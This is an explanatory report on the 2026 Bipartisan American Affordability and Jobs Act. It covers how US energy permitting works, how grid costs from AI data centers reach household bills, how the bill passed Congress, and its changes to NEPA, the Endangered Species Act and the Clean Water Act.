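# The 2026 US energy permitting law and AI data centers

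## What is energy permitting, and what did Congress change in 2026?

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 speeds up federal approval of power plants, transmission lines, pipelines, mines and other projects, and makes large data centers pay more of the grid costs they cause. The press mostly calls it BAAJA. The Senate took up the bill on 9 November 2026, six days after the midterm elections, and President Trump signed it on 3 December. The White House, in *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026), promised faster permits, lower costs and more jobs.

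Permitting is the set of government reviews and approvals a project needs before construction can start. The United States has no single energy permit, so a developer needs approvals from several offices, each with its own rules and schedule. This is because Congress passed the main environmental statutes one at a time, mostly between 1966 and 1973, assigned them to different agencies, and left the states in charge of much of the rest. Supporters of the Act complain that energy projects wait years to reach the grid. Many environmental groups reply that the Act weakens safeguards and makes it harder for communities to challenge a project, as the Associated Press reported in *Senate advances sweeping energy legislation in first major action since midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026).

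### One project and its approvals

Suppose a company wants to build a 300-megawatt wind farm on private ranchland and a 90-mile power line to carry its electricity to a city in the next state. The line would cross federal rangeland and several streams and wetlands.

Because the rangeland is federal, the company needs a right-of-way from the Bureau of Land Management, the Interior Department agency that manages such land. Granting one is a federal action, so the Bureau has to follow the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. A federal permit or federal money can trigger the same requirement. A project on private land that needs neither can be built without a NEPA review.

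NEPA has three levels of review, and the agency decides which applies. The lightest is the categorical exclusion. The U.S. Senate's *Substitute amendment to Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the sponsors' revised text of 7 November, defines a categorical exclusion as a category of actions that "normally does not significantly affect the quality of the human environment". Replacing worn poles on an existing power line might qualify, and the paperwork can be very short.

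If no exclusion fits and the agency doesn't know whether the effects will be significant, it writes an environmental assessment. The review ends if the assessment leads to a "finding of no significant impact". Otherwise, the agency prepares a fuller study called an environmental impact statement. It announces what it will examine, publishes a draft that compares the project with alternatives (including not building it), takes public comments, answers them in a final version and signs a record of decision. In 2023 Congress set limits of one year and 75 pages for an assessment, and two years and 150 pages for most impact statements, though agencies can extend the deadlines. A new 90-mile line would probably need the full statement.

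NEPA requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects, but it doesn't forbid them from approving a harmful project. The Bureau may conclude that the line will spoil a valley and approve it anyway, provided it studied the matter properly. The Supreme Court has read the statute this way for decades, and the November substitute stated explicitly that nothing in NEPA "mandates a particular outcome". Developers fear the time a review takes and the chance that a judge will later find the study inadequate.

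The Endangered Species Act can stop a project. If whooping cranes migrate through the area, section 7 of the Act requires the Bureau to consult the US Fish and Wildlife Service. For whales or salmon, it would consult the National Marine Fisheries Service instead. If the Service agrees in writing that the line is unlikely to harm the cranes, the consultation ends. If not, the two agencies begin a formal consultation, which normally takes up to 135 days and ends in a biological opinion on whether the project would jeopardize the species' survival. If the opinion finds that it would, the Service must suggest alternatives that avoid jeopardy, if any exist, and the Bureau can hardly approve the original plan.

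Filling wetlands to build tower foundations also requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers under section 404 of the Clean Water Act. Small crossings can often use a nationwide permit, a standing approval for a type of work with minor effects, while larger ones need an individual permit. Under section 401 of the same law, the state, or a Tribe that has taken on this authority, must first certify that the discharge will meet water quality standards. The state has up to a year to decide, and if it refuses, the Corps cannot issue the permit. New York used this power in 2016 to block the Constitution gas pipeline after federal regulators had approved it.

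Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act also requires the Bureau to look for historic places in the line's path. These include old buildings, burial grounds, and sites of religious importance to Tribes. The Bureau consults the state's historic preservation officer and any affected Tribes and tries to agree with them on ways to avoid or reduce the damage, but it makes the final decision.

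These federal approvals don't let the company build towers on private land. For that, it needs approval from each state along the route, where a utility commission or siting board decides whether the line is needed and where it may run. A commission has little reason to favor a line that mainly serves neighboring states. The turbines need a separate approval, from the county in some states and from a state board in others.

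The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate electricity transmission, wholesale power sales and interstate gas pipelines. Before the Act, it could override a state's refusal of a power line only inside corridors that the Energy Department had designated as being of national interest. The Act extends this authority beyond those corridors, according to the law firm Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development, Shift Data Center Costs* (2026).

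A gas plant needs somewhat different permits from a wind farm. It needs air permits under the Clean Air Act, normally from a state agency, and a discharge permit if it releases cooling water into a river. It may also need a new pipeline. If the pipeline crosses state lines, FERC approves the route, leads the NEPA review and issues a certificate that lets the company take land by eminent domain. Interstate power lines have never routinely had an equivalent federal approval, which is one reason they have been harder to site than interstate gas pipelines.

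The bill's sponsors tried to change nearly every step in this process. *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), the Institute for Progress think tank's guide to the bill as introduced in September, has separate chapters on NEPA, the Clean Water Act, historic preservation and endangered species. It describes NEPA reviews as burdensome and vulnerable to litigation. The guide is sympathetic to the bill, and opponents would dispute that description.

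### How power reaches a data center

A power plant generates electricity, and a transformer beside it raises the voltage because high-voltage lines lose less energy over distance. Transmission lines carry the power to substations near customers, where other transformers lower the voltage. The local utility's distribution wires then carry it the last few miles to houses. A large data center often has its own substation connected directly to the transmission line. Some developers instead build on-site generation, meaning a power plant at the data center itself, with or without a grid connection.

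Utilities and specialist companies own the wires, but in areas with about two-thirds of national demand, a regional grid operator runs the system. These operators are formally called "regional transmission organizations" or "independent system operators". They decide from minute to minute which plants run, manage the wholesale markets and plan new lines. The largest, PJM, covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers. In most of the Southeast and much of the West, utilities do these jobs themselves. FERC oversees transmission and wholesale sales, while state commissions oversee local utilities and their rates. Most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

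Before a power plant can connect to the grid, its developer must wait in a queue while the grid operator studies which upgrades the connection would require. In many regions, the wait lasts years. Orrick reports that the Act requires regional grid operators to combine these studies with their planning of new transmission and to repeat the process at least every two years.

The Act's data center rules start at 20 megawatts. A megawatt is a million watts, a rate of electricity use at a given moment, and a megawatt-hour is what a one-megawatt load uses in an hour. A data center that drew 20 megawatts around the clock would use 175,200 megawatt-hours a year (20 × 8,760 hours). An average American home uses roughly 10.5 megawatt-hours a year, so the data center would use as much as about 16,700 homes. Real facilities run below their maximum, and at 80% of it the figure falls to about 13,300 homes.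 Twenty megawatts is small by AI standards, since the biggest developers now plan one-gigawatt campuses, which are fifty times larger.

### How grid costs reach a household bill

A utility with a local monopoly does not set its own prices. A state commission decides how much revenue it may collect in a year, using a formula that looks roughly like this:

allowed revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

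The rate base is the value of everything the utility has built and not yet written off. The commission divides the total among classes of customer, such as households and factories, based largely on how much power each class uses and how much it adds to demand in the busiest hours. The commission then turns each class's share into rates.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million on lines and a substation for one new data center, earns a 7% return and depreciates the equipment over 40 years. In the first year, it charges customers $9.5 million before taxes and upkeep, made up of $7 million in return and $2.5 million in depreciation. If households cover 40% of shared grid costs, they pay $3.8 million of this when the commission treats the equipment as part of the shared grid, and nothing when it assigns the equipment to the data center. The rules for dividing these costs among customers are called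 cost allocation.

FERC approves transmission rates. The local utility pays its share of the regional grid's costs and passes it on to its ratepayers, the households and businesses that pay its regulated rates. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat and one of the bill's four sponsors, called the result "data center free-loading" in a statement printed in ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026).

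A data center can raise other customers' rates even if it pays for its own substation and wires, because the wholesale price of power goes up for every buyer when demand grows faster than supply. But a big customer can also lower other people's rates, because its payments help cover the fixed costs of the existing grid. The net effect depends on how much spare capacity the local system has and on the terms the data center signed.

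### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers used about 4.4% of US electricity in 2023, according to the Energy Department, which forecast at the time that the share would reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). In an update from the department's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate 11.8% by 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The central estimate is 649 terawatt-hours a year, about what 62 million homes use. Marshall (2026), in *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, describes the increase as a possible doubling, which would put present use near 325 terawatt-hours.

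The laboratory's forecast starts from planned shipments of computing hardware. Smith and colleagues estimate how much electricity each device uses in a year, then add simulations of the cooling systems. Because this forecast is based on equipment that companies intend to buy, it is sounder than one that adds up developers' requests to utilities. A developer may send requests to several utilities but build only one data center. Still, a forecast based on shipments becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes.

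For 2035 the numbers are much less settled. The research firm BloombergNEF expects data center demand of 194 gigawatts by then, or 20% of US power, according to James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. Seven months earlier the firm's figure was 106 gigawatts, and that was already 36% above its projection of April 2025. So the forecast grew about two and a half times in 15 months. Perhaps the firm was catching up with a real boom, but anyone planning a power line around the 2035 figure should expect it to move again. (Gigawatts and terawatt-hours do not compare directly. The laboratory's 649 terawatt-hours, spread evenly over a year, would average 74 gigawatts.)

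National forecasts for the next year or so are more modest. The US Energy Information Administration expects total electricity use to rise by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). It expects commercial use, which includes data centers, offices and shops, to rise by 3.7% and 2.8% in those years. Even these rates are faster than in most of the 2010s, when US demand barely grew. Because data centers cluster, a couple of percent nationally can mean far faster growth for a single utility in Virginia or Texas.

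### The main parts of the Act

The bill has three versions: S. 5653, which the sponsors introduced on 30 September; their substitute of 7 November; and H.R. 2347, which became law. The parts below come from the enacted text, as summarized in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2025) on the bill tracker LegiList. Orrick is the source for lawsuits and transmission planning, and ABC News is the source for permit certainty, which means limits on an administration's power to undo approvals.

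| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| NEPA | Narrows the federal actions that trigger review and exempts more types of project |
| Clean Water Act | Narrows state water quality certification, lengthens discharge permits and limits review time for dredge-and-fill permits |
| Endangered species | Shortens timelines for certain requirements |
| Historic preservation | Limits the types of project that trigger review |
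| Lawsuits | Limits federal courts' power to halt projects that break certain laws |
| Permit certainty | Curtails the government's ability to roll back final permits |
| Transmission | Requires regional and interregional planning and widens FERC's power to approve interstate lines |
| Data centers | Directs FERC to protect ratepayers from costs tied to large computing loads |
| Oil and gas | Removes permit requirements for onshore drilling on nonfederal land |
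| Other energy | Speeds up renewable, geothermal, hydropower, nuclear and offshore projects |
| Tax | Exempts certain damages for sexual acts from income tax, a measure unrelated to energy |

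## How did the bill pass the Senate and become law?

In 2024 the Senate energy committee approved an earlier bipartisan permitting bill, the Energy Permitting Reform Act, but the full Senate never voted on it. Separate talks between the Senate environment committee and the House Natural Resources Committee stalled before that Congress ended, according to *Still Missing Pieces* (2025), the lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group's chart of the bills then under consideration.

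### The SPEED Act and the Senate talks

The House acted first, passing the Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act, or SPEED Act, by 221 votes to 196 on 18 December 2025. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat, led the effort to pass it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). The SPEED Act dealt mainly with NEPA and was much narrower than the law that followed. Tiber Creek Group lists separate House bills to change the Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act and how power line costs are allocated.

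Eleven Democrats voted for the SPEED Act, and one Republican, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, voted against it. It might have won more Democrats without a change in its final week. Two Republicans from coastal states, Andy Harris of Maryland and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, demanded language that let the administration keep blocking some offshore wind projects. The American Clean Power Association, a trade group whose members include wind developers, then withdrew its support. Its chief executive, Jason Grumet, complained that the amendment "fundamentally changed" a bipartisan bill, according to *House backs bill to speed permitting reviews*, a report on the website of the radio station AM 590 The Answer.

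The SPEED Act had little chance in the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 of 100 votes and Republicans held well under 60 seats. Democratic Senators Sheldon Whitehouse, Martin Heinrich and Brian Schatz opposed it. Whitehouse's and Heinrich's opposition mattered most because they were the senior Democrats on the environment and energy committees and were already negotiating a broader bill with the committees' Republican chairs.

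Days after the House vote, the administration suspended five offshore wind projects off the East Coast, citing unspecified national security concerns. Whitehouse and Heinrich broke off the permitting talks in response. Federal judges intervened and the projects moved forward, according to ABC News' *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals* (2026), and the two senators later resumed negotiations. The episode largely explains why permit certainty became a central Democratic demand, since it showed that a developer with every federal approval and half-built turbines could still be ordered to stop.

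### The deal of 30 September

On 30 September 2026, four senators announced an agreement and introduced it as S. 5653. The Republicans were Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, who chairs the environment committee, and Mike Lee of Utah, who chairs the energy committee. Their Democratic counterparts were Whitehouse of Rhode Island and Heinrich of New Mexico.

Each senator gave reasons for supporting the bill in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*. Lee wanted a faster, cheaper process and noted that the country had built the Hoover Dam and the Golden Gate Bridge "in years, not decades". Capito wanted quicker approval for infrastructure in general to meet growing demand for power. Heinrich stressed that data centers should pay for the grid upgrades they require and that Tribes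 should keep their right to formal consultation. Whitehouse hoped to "flood the grid with clean, affordable energy" but called the bill a compromise.

Roughly, Republicans got shorter reviews and tighter limits on lawsuits, while Democrats got permit certainty, wider federal authority over transmission and the data center charges. But both parties had reason to want permit certainty, since it can protect a wind farm from Trump and a gas pipeline from a future Democratic president. In *House Passes Historic Permitting Reform Legislation* (2026), Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the bill partly because it "ensures permits can’t be canceled for political reasons". He also cited firm deadlines for federal reviews and an end to what he saw as activists' misuse of the courts.

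Whitehouse was not fully satisfied on the day of the announcement. ABC News reported that Democrats still wanted to know how the bill would stop the administration from blocking wind and solar projects. The White House endorsed the deal immediately.

The sponsors planned to hold the vote in the "lame duck" session, between the midterm elections and the start of the new Congress. Brad Campbell, president of the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental advocacy group, called this schedule "indefensible", arguing that it left no room for public input or amendments and that the elections could only improve the prospects for a more balanced bill.

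### Pass it now, or wait for January?

Campbell was right about how the elections would affect Democratic power. On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027, helped by anger over data centers and rising electricity prices. Voters also approved 46 of 47 ballot measures to restrict large data centers, according to *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), a letter to the House from a group of energy, environmental and administrative law scholars.

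Some Democrats now saw no reason to accept a bill that their party had negotiated from the minority. ABC News reported that they wanted to start again in January and write a law that helped clean energy while limiting the growth of oil, gas and mining. The office of Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader and expected next speaker, said the bill "falls short" in a number of areas.

The law scholars also objected to the procedure. They noted that the bill was 614 pages long and asked for hearings, committee markups (sessions in which members amend a bill line by line), committee reports and a proper floor debate. They argued that a bill raising so many factual and legal questions needed, at a minimum, evidence before a vote. They also complained that most public discussion concerned clean energy and transmission, although in their view AI data centers and fossil fuel companies would benefit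 most.

The sponsors replied that households were already paying too much for electricity. "Americans can’t afford to wait for lower electricity prices," Heinrich said. This Congress also ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies. After that, the sponsors would have had to renegotiate the whole deal with new committee chairs, and Republicans might not have agreed to the same terms.

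The case for waiting also had a practical weakness, because a Democratic Congress would still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Trump was eager for the November bill, which he called a "BIG WIN for U.S. ENERGY INDEPENDENCE and DOMINANCE", but on the day of the first vote he repeated that he opposed wind energy. He probably would not have signed a bill designed to favor wind and solar over gas. Democrats might still have used their majorities to win better terms, because Trump wanted a permitting law. They would have been betting that the extra bargaining power was worth leaving wind and solar permits exposed for another year or so.

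### The substitute of 7 November

Four days after the election, the sponsors released a substitute that replaced the entire September text. They hoped to win over more members, though they modestly described it as "clarifying, conforming, and technical edits" in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Whitehouse, Capito, Lee Release Substitute Amendment*.

The clearest concession concerned Tribal consultation, which Heinrich said the new text would strengthen. He said the final package required agencies to consult Tribes at each step of historic preservation review, according to The Dispute Index's *BAAJA permitting bill* (2026), an online guide to the controversy. He also said he had worked in feedback from Tribes and from New Mexicans. Whitehouse thanked environmental and labor organizations and Tribal leaders for their suggestions. Capito described the changes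 as "targeted" and said they preserved the foundation of the bill.

Her description seems fair, because the substitute kept the main bargain and did not win over the main opponents. The law scholars wrote that the sponsors' final amendment "did nothing to allay concerns" about the bill's harms or its hurried passage. Tribal organizations and Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, still said the bill undermined Tribal consultation.

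### Ten days in the Senate

The Senate first voted on the bill on 9 November, when it agreed 73–25 to end debate on whether to take it up. News reports described this as the vote to take the bill up, but the Senate agreed to that motion the next day. Ending debate is called cloture, and a bill that faces determined opposition can need it before the Senate takes the bill up, before a vote on a major amendment and again before the final vote. The sponsors needed 60 votes each time.

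The figures below come from The Dispute Index and LegiList's *HR 2347* (2025), which also lists the two House votes on the bill itself.

| Date | What the Senate decided | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | To end debate on taking up the bill | 73 | 25 |
| 10 November | To take up the bill | 62 | 21 |
| 16 November | To end debate on the substitute | 70 | 27 |
| 18 November | To waive budget rules that could have blocked the bill | 70 | 26 |
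| 18 November | To adopt the substitute | 69 | 27 |
| 18 November | To end debate on the amended bill | 65 | 31 |
| 19 November | To pass the bill | 62 | 33 |

Opposition grew from 25 votes to 33 in ten days. Senators often vote to open debate on a bill they dislike because they hope to change it, which probably explains some of the increase. The four sponsors supported the bill and Markey opposed it at every stage that The Dispute Index tracked.

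Attempts to change the bill on the Senate floor failed. Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, held up the final vote while they pressed for amendments, including one to ban data centers on public lands and another to stop the administration from canceling clean energy grants for "purely political purposes". Individual senators can delay a bill by refusing to let the chamber skip steps, but they cannot force a vote on their amendments. Republicans blocked Merkley's attempt to guarantee votes, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026).

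Merkley accused the sponsors of breaking a promise of "a robust amendment process". The Senate passed the bill without adopting any amendments from rank-and-file members. The sponsors had a motive to avoid such amendments, since a popular one from either party could have driven away votes from the other. But with no such amendments adopted, four senators and their staffs settled nearly all the contents of a very large law, and other members could influence it only in private.

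The Senate passed the bill on 19 November by 62 votes to 33. Fifteen Democrats, about a third of those voting, supported it, including the minority leader, Chuck Schumer. Two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, voted against it.

### Why a tax bill carried the text

By then the permitting text had moved from S. 5653 to H.R. 2347, an unrelated tax bill. Lloyd Smucker, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced H.R. 2347 in March 2025 to exempt certain damages for sexual acts from income tax, whether or not the victim had medical records or visible injuries. According to LegiList, the House passed it on 27 April 2026. Capito then offered the permitting text as an amendment to it.

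Congress often does this, usually for two reasons that probably apply here. The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to begin in the House, and the House sends back Senate bills that it believes break this rule. Using a bill that has already passed the House avoids this problem and also saves time. Because the House had already passed H.R. 2347, it only had to decide whether to agree to the Senate's amendment. A new Senate bill could have gone to several House committees first, and the session had about six weeks left.

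This route also made changes riskier, because if the House had altered any provision, the Senate would have had to vote again before 3 January. Members who wanted better protections for Tribes or tighter rules for gas plants therefore had to choose between accepting the Senate's exact text and seriously risking that no law would pass.

### Supporters and opponents

In the last week of November, the lobbying moved to the House. The bill divided groups that normally work with the Democratic Party and put renewable energy companies on the same side as oil and gas producers.

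Its supporters included:

- the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, and many industrial unions, according to Geman (2026), in *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump*
- major business groups, for which Geman describes the bill as a top priority
- the American Clean Power Association, which had abandoned the SPEED Act but urged senators to move this bill forward, as The Dispute Index records
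- other major trade groups for clean energy and for oil and gas, as ABC News reported

Its opponents included:

- the NAACP, the oldest large civil rights organization in the country, and other civil rights groups, according to Williams (2026), in *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats*
- the Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation, which ABC News named among the major environmental groups against it
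- the League of Conservation Voters, which published *Environmental Organizations Send Letter to House of Representatives on BAAJA* (2026), a joint appeal dated 27 November
- Friends of the Earth, which gathered opponents' material in *Resources Opposing Senate Permitting Reform Bill BAAJA* (2026)
- the Center for Biological Diversity, Earthjustice, the Environmental Integrity Project and the Conservation Law Foundation, all environmental groups that criticized it publicly
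- Tribal, historic preservation and public health groups, which urged the House to improve the bill or kill it, according to Treisman (2026), in *Unpacking BAAJA, the permitting reform bill*

The unions and the renewable companies expected the law to lead to more construction, including of clean power. Most of the environmental groups expected it to help gas plants and pipelines at least as much as clean power.

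Some of the strongest criticism came from Democrats who wanted a permitting law. On 24 November seven House Democrats with responsibility for public lands and Tribal affairs wrote to their colleagues that permitting reform must be a priority because it could lower energy costs and emissions. The signers included Jared Huffman of California, the senior Democrat on the Natural Resources Committee. But they called the Senate's bill "fatally flawed" and warned that its historic preservation title would threaten Tribal sovereignty. The climate writer Brad Johnson published their letter in *Public Lands Democrats* (2026).

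### The House vote and the signing

The House Rules Committee, which sets the terms for floor debates, met on 30 November to consider the Senate's text. The next day the House adopted a rule for the debate by 213 votes to 210. Members normally vote on rules along party lines, whatever they think of the bill. Golden, who had helped steer the SPEED Act, was the only Democrat in favor, and Victoria Spartz of Indiana was the only Republican against, according to *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*, a vote tracker run by More Than Just Parks, an advocacy group that opposed the bill.

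This was the bill's narrowest vote in either chamber. It mattered because suspension, a faster procedure that leaders could have used without a rule, takes a two-thirds majority, and the bill never had that much support in the House.

After the debate, Westerman's motion to agree to the Senate's text seemed to pass on a voice vote. Huffman demanded a recorded vote, and the House approved the bill 249 to 176. The yes votes came from 202 Republicans, 46 Democrats and one independent. The no votes came from 165 Democrats and 11 Republicans, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

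The bill needed Democratic votes to pass the House. With 425 members voting, a majority was 213, and the bill had 203 votes without Democrats, so it needed at least 10 of the 46 Democrats who supported it. Chastain (2026) reports in *House Passes Permitting Reform Bill With 46 Democrats Joining Republicans* that those supporters included James Clyburn and Steny Hoyer, both former members of the party's House leadership.

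The current House Democratic leaders voted no, although Schumer had voted yes in the Senate. In a statement before the vote, they said the bill "guts the National Environmental Policy Act", undermines Tribal sovereignty and "eliminates judicial review". They also objected that it included no legal guarantee that the administration would follow through on low-carbon energy projects.

The Act still allows lawsuits but limits how long opponents have to file them and what a court can order, so the claim about judicial review was too strong. The objection about low-carbon projects was harder to answer, because Trump's agencies would carry out much of the law.

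Trump signed the bill on 3 December at the Interior Department's headquarters. He predicted the biggest boom in infrastructure investment since the country built its interstate highways, and his administration estimated new energy investment at $1.5 trillion, according to Portuondo (2026), *Trump signs permitting bill into law*. Whitehouse had backed the bill to get more renewable energy built, a goal Trump has shown little interest in supporting. The signing started deadlines for FERC, the Interior Department and other agencies to write rules implementing the Act. Geman expects new lobbying fights over those rules, including those on transmission planning, data center payments and the standards for reviewing renewable projects.

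## How does the law speed up environmental reviews and permits?

The Act saves the most time by excusing projects from federal review altogether. For projects that still need a review, it gives agencies less to study, sets a deadline for almost every step and penalizes senior officials who miss one. It does this by amending NEPA, the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Water Act and the National Historic Preservation Act.

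Much of the published analysis describes earlier versions of the bill. The sponsors' November substitute is a close guide to the law because Congress adopted it without amendments from other members, while the September bill is a less reliable guide.

### NEPA: which projects need a review

NEPA applies only to a "major federal action". Even before the Act, some federal decisions needed no study, such as those over which an agency has no discretion (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Act adds to the list of federal actions that do not trigger a review and exempts more types of project, according to LegiList.

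Some of the new exemptions are for work on existing routes. *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supports new categorical exclusions for replacing the wires on existing power lines and for upgrading existing gas pipelines. *BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026) says that certain geothermal tests and small infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million also qualify, but cautions that not every pipeline or geothermal plant would be exempt. The law scholars who opposed the bill wrote to senators on 13 November that it was "exempting gas pipelines from review", a broader claim than these examples support.

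The September bill also let an agency combine two or more exclusions to cover one project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). For example, an agency might apply one exclusion to a geothermal company's test well and another to the access road. Agencies could not combine overlapping exclusions that depend on size, acreage or cost. Otherwise, a developer could split a large project into pieces that each fell under a limit.

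Under the same version, an agency could skip its own study if a state, a Tribe or another federal program had carried out an equivalent one. Bookbinder, an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, objected in a 30 October memo that nothing required the substitute review to be adequate. That seems overstated, since the Congressional Research Service describes a test that the review be "functionally equivalent". But an agency could apply that test loosely. California's review law is in some ways stricter than NEPA, while many states have no comparable law.

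### NEPA: who leads and what they study

When several agencies must approve a project, one of them leads the review. Under the 2023 amendments to NEPA, a dispute over which agency should lead could go to the White House Council on Environmental Quality after 45 days, and the council then had 40 days to decide. According to summaries of the September bill, it set a 21-day limit for choosing a lead agency. That version also made the lead agency's decision on the level of review binding on the others. For example, the Army Corps of Engineers could not demand a full impact statement if the Bureau of Land Management, as lead agency, had chosen a shorter assessment.

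Under the substitute, agencies were to consider the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of their decisions, a phrase Congress had already added to NEPA in 2023. The Supreme Court narrowed the scope of reviews further in 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. It held that a study of a crude oil railway did not have to cover the drilling and refining at either end. By the same reasoning, a study of a gas pipeline could probably leave out the wells that supply the pipeline and the power plant that burns the gas.

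Under a more disputed change in the substitute, an agency does not have to consider research published after it announces that it will prepare a review. Bookbinder (2026), in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, points out that agencies normally have to consider everything people submit before the comment deadline, which can be years after the announcement. He sees no purpose in the change except to limit unfavorable information, but it would also prevent a late study from forcing an agency to redo work it has nearly finished. Still, a fixed cutoff applies equally to a minor modeling paper and a survey that finds a rare bird nesting on the site. The agency could consider either one, but NEPA would no longer require it to.

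The September bill gave each agency 180 days to revise its NEPA procedures. That period would end on 1 June 2027 if counted from the signing.

### Deadlines, penalties and the right to sue

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, a law mainly about the federal debt limit, set the one-year and two-year deadlines. If an agency missed a deadline without extending it, the developer could ask a court to set a new one, normally no more than 90 days away. The act left out changes to lawsuits and broader reforms for transmission and pipelines, according to the Business Council for Sustainable Energy (BCSE), a trade group.

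The Act sets deadlines for nearly every stage of a review and adds new ways to enforce them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026), an analysis of the text the Senate passed. Summaries of the September bill also list one-year deadlines for more than 40 types of project. The count of project types and the 21-day limit for choosing a lead agency come from a text that the sponsors later replaced. The current limits are in H.R. 2347.

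If an agency misses a deadline, the Act can require it to reassign staff time to the late review. If the delay continues, the head of a "key" permitting agency may not travel more than 25 miles from headquarters. In the September bill, this limit applied to official business and exempted only the secretary of defense. An interior secretary with one badly overdue permit could therefore not make official visits to most of the public land the department manages. The bill also required senior career managers responsible for the review to spend at least half their workweek fixing the problem. Bookbinder doubts that these penalties are constitutional.

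Agencies have few valid excuses for missing a deadline. The federation lists natural disasters, national emergencies and government shutdowns of more than two weeks, but a shortage of staff or money does not count. An agency must prove its excuse by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil lawsuits require.

Developers could enforce the September bill's deadlines in court, as Bookbinder's October memo explains, but a court order to decide by a certain date would not require the agency to approve the project. Some companies will also hesitate to sue the office that is about to rule on their permit. Strict deadlines may also cause delay earlier, because an agency worried about missing one has a reason to keep asking for information before it accepts an application as complete.

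### Endangered species

Under the old rules, the 135 days normally allowed for a formal section 7 consultation began only when the wildlife agency had the information it needed. LegiList reports that the new law shortens some timelines for threatened and endangered species. The substitute also had provisions for work in existing rights-of-way and for decisions on which species to protect.

The substitute went much further by letting the Interior Department transfer consultation duties to states. A state could then judge, in place of the federal wildlife agencies, whether a federally approved project within its borders would jeopardize a species. Interior could approve a transfer based on the state's "current or future" capability, so a state might take over before it had hired biologists to do the work.

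Bookbinder calls this an effective repeal of the Endangered Species Act in states that oppose species protection. It isn't a literal repeal. Section 9, the general ban on killing or harming protected animals, is not among the parts of the US Code that the September bill affected, according to the Government Publishing Office's record of S. 5653. But a section 7 opinion can permit a certain number of accidental deaths, and a developer who stays within that number does not violate section 9. If a state can write the opinion, it may be able to weaken both protections. The effect will depend largely on which states apply and how closely Interior supervises them.

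### Clean water and state certification

States have used section 401 of the Clean Water Act to stop or reshape federally approved projects. In 1994 the Supreme Court allowed Washington State to require a minimum water flow below a proposed dam to protect salmon and steelhead, even though the dam threatened the fish mainly by diverting water rather than by releasing pollution. States could therefore consider a project's wider effects on a river.

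The Act narrows this review. Under the substitute, a state that refused certification had to show by clear and convincing evidence that no change or reasonable condition would let the project meet water quality standards. Courts usually presume that an agency acted lawfully, so this provision reverses the normal burden of proof. It applies only to refusals, so a state that approves a damaging project does not have to meet the same standard if a downstream town sues.

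Seventeen state attorneys general objected to changes in the bill, including those to section 401, in a letter of 9 November. Legal Planet's *What BAAJA Would Do to Clean Water Act Section 401* (2026), an article on a blog run by two California law schools, said the September version took an ax to the section. C2ES Action, a climate advocacy group that supported the bill, then hired the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) to assess the main legal concerns of the attorneys general. The firm concluded that states could still enforce their water quality standards, including the "designated uses" of a river, such as fish habitat or swimming. It called the new burden of proof "likely meaningful" but far from insurmountable.

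The law firm's point about designated uses matters because Washington relied on one in the 1994 case. A state with clear, up-to-date standards should therefore keep much of its power, while one with vague standards will struggle to prove that no condition could fix a project. Bookbinder goes further, claiming that the substitute exempted gas pipelines and transmission lines from section 401 except for minor discharges such as those from compressor stations. LegiList's summary of the final text mentions a narrower scope of review but no such exemption. If Bookbinder's reading is correct, New York could no longer block a pipeline over damage to the streams it crosses, as it did with the Constitution pipeline in 2016.

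On 2 December, the day before the signing, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released a rule on the same subject that sharply curtails state oversight of pipelines, mines and other energy projects, according to Portuondo. The EPA had narrowed state reviews in 2020 and widened them again in 2023, so a later administration could reverse this rule too, but it would need Congress to reverse the Act.

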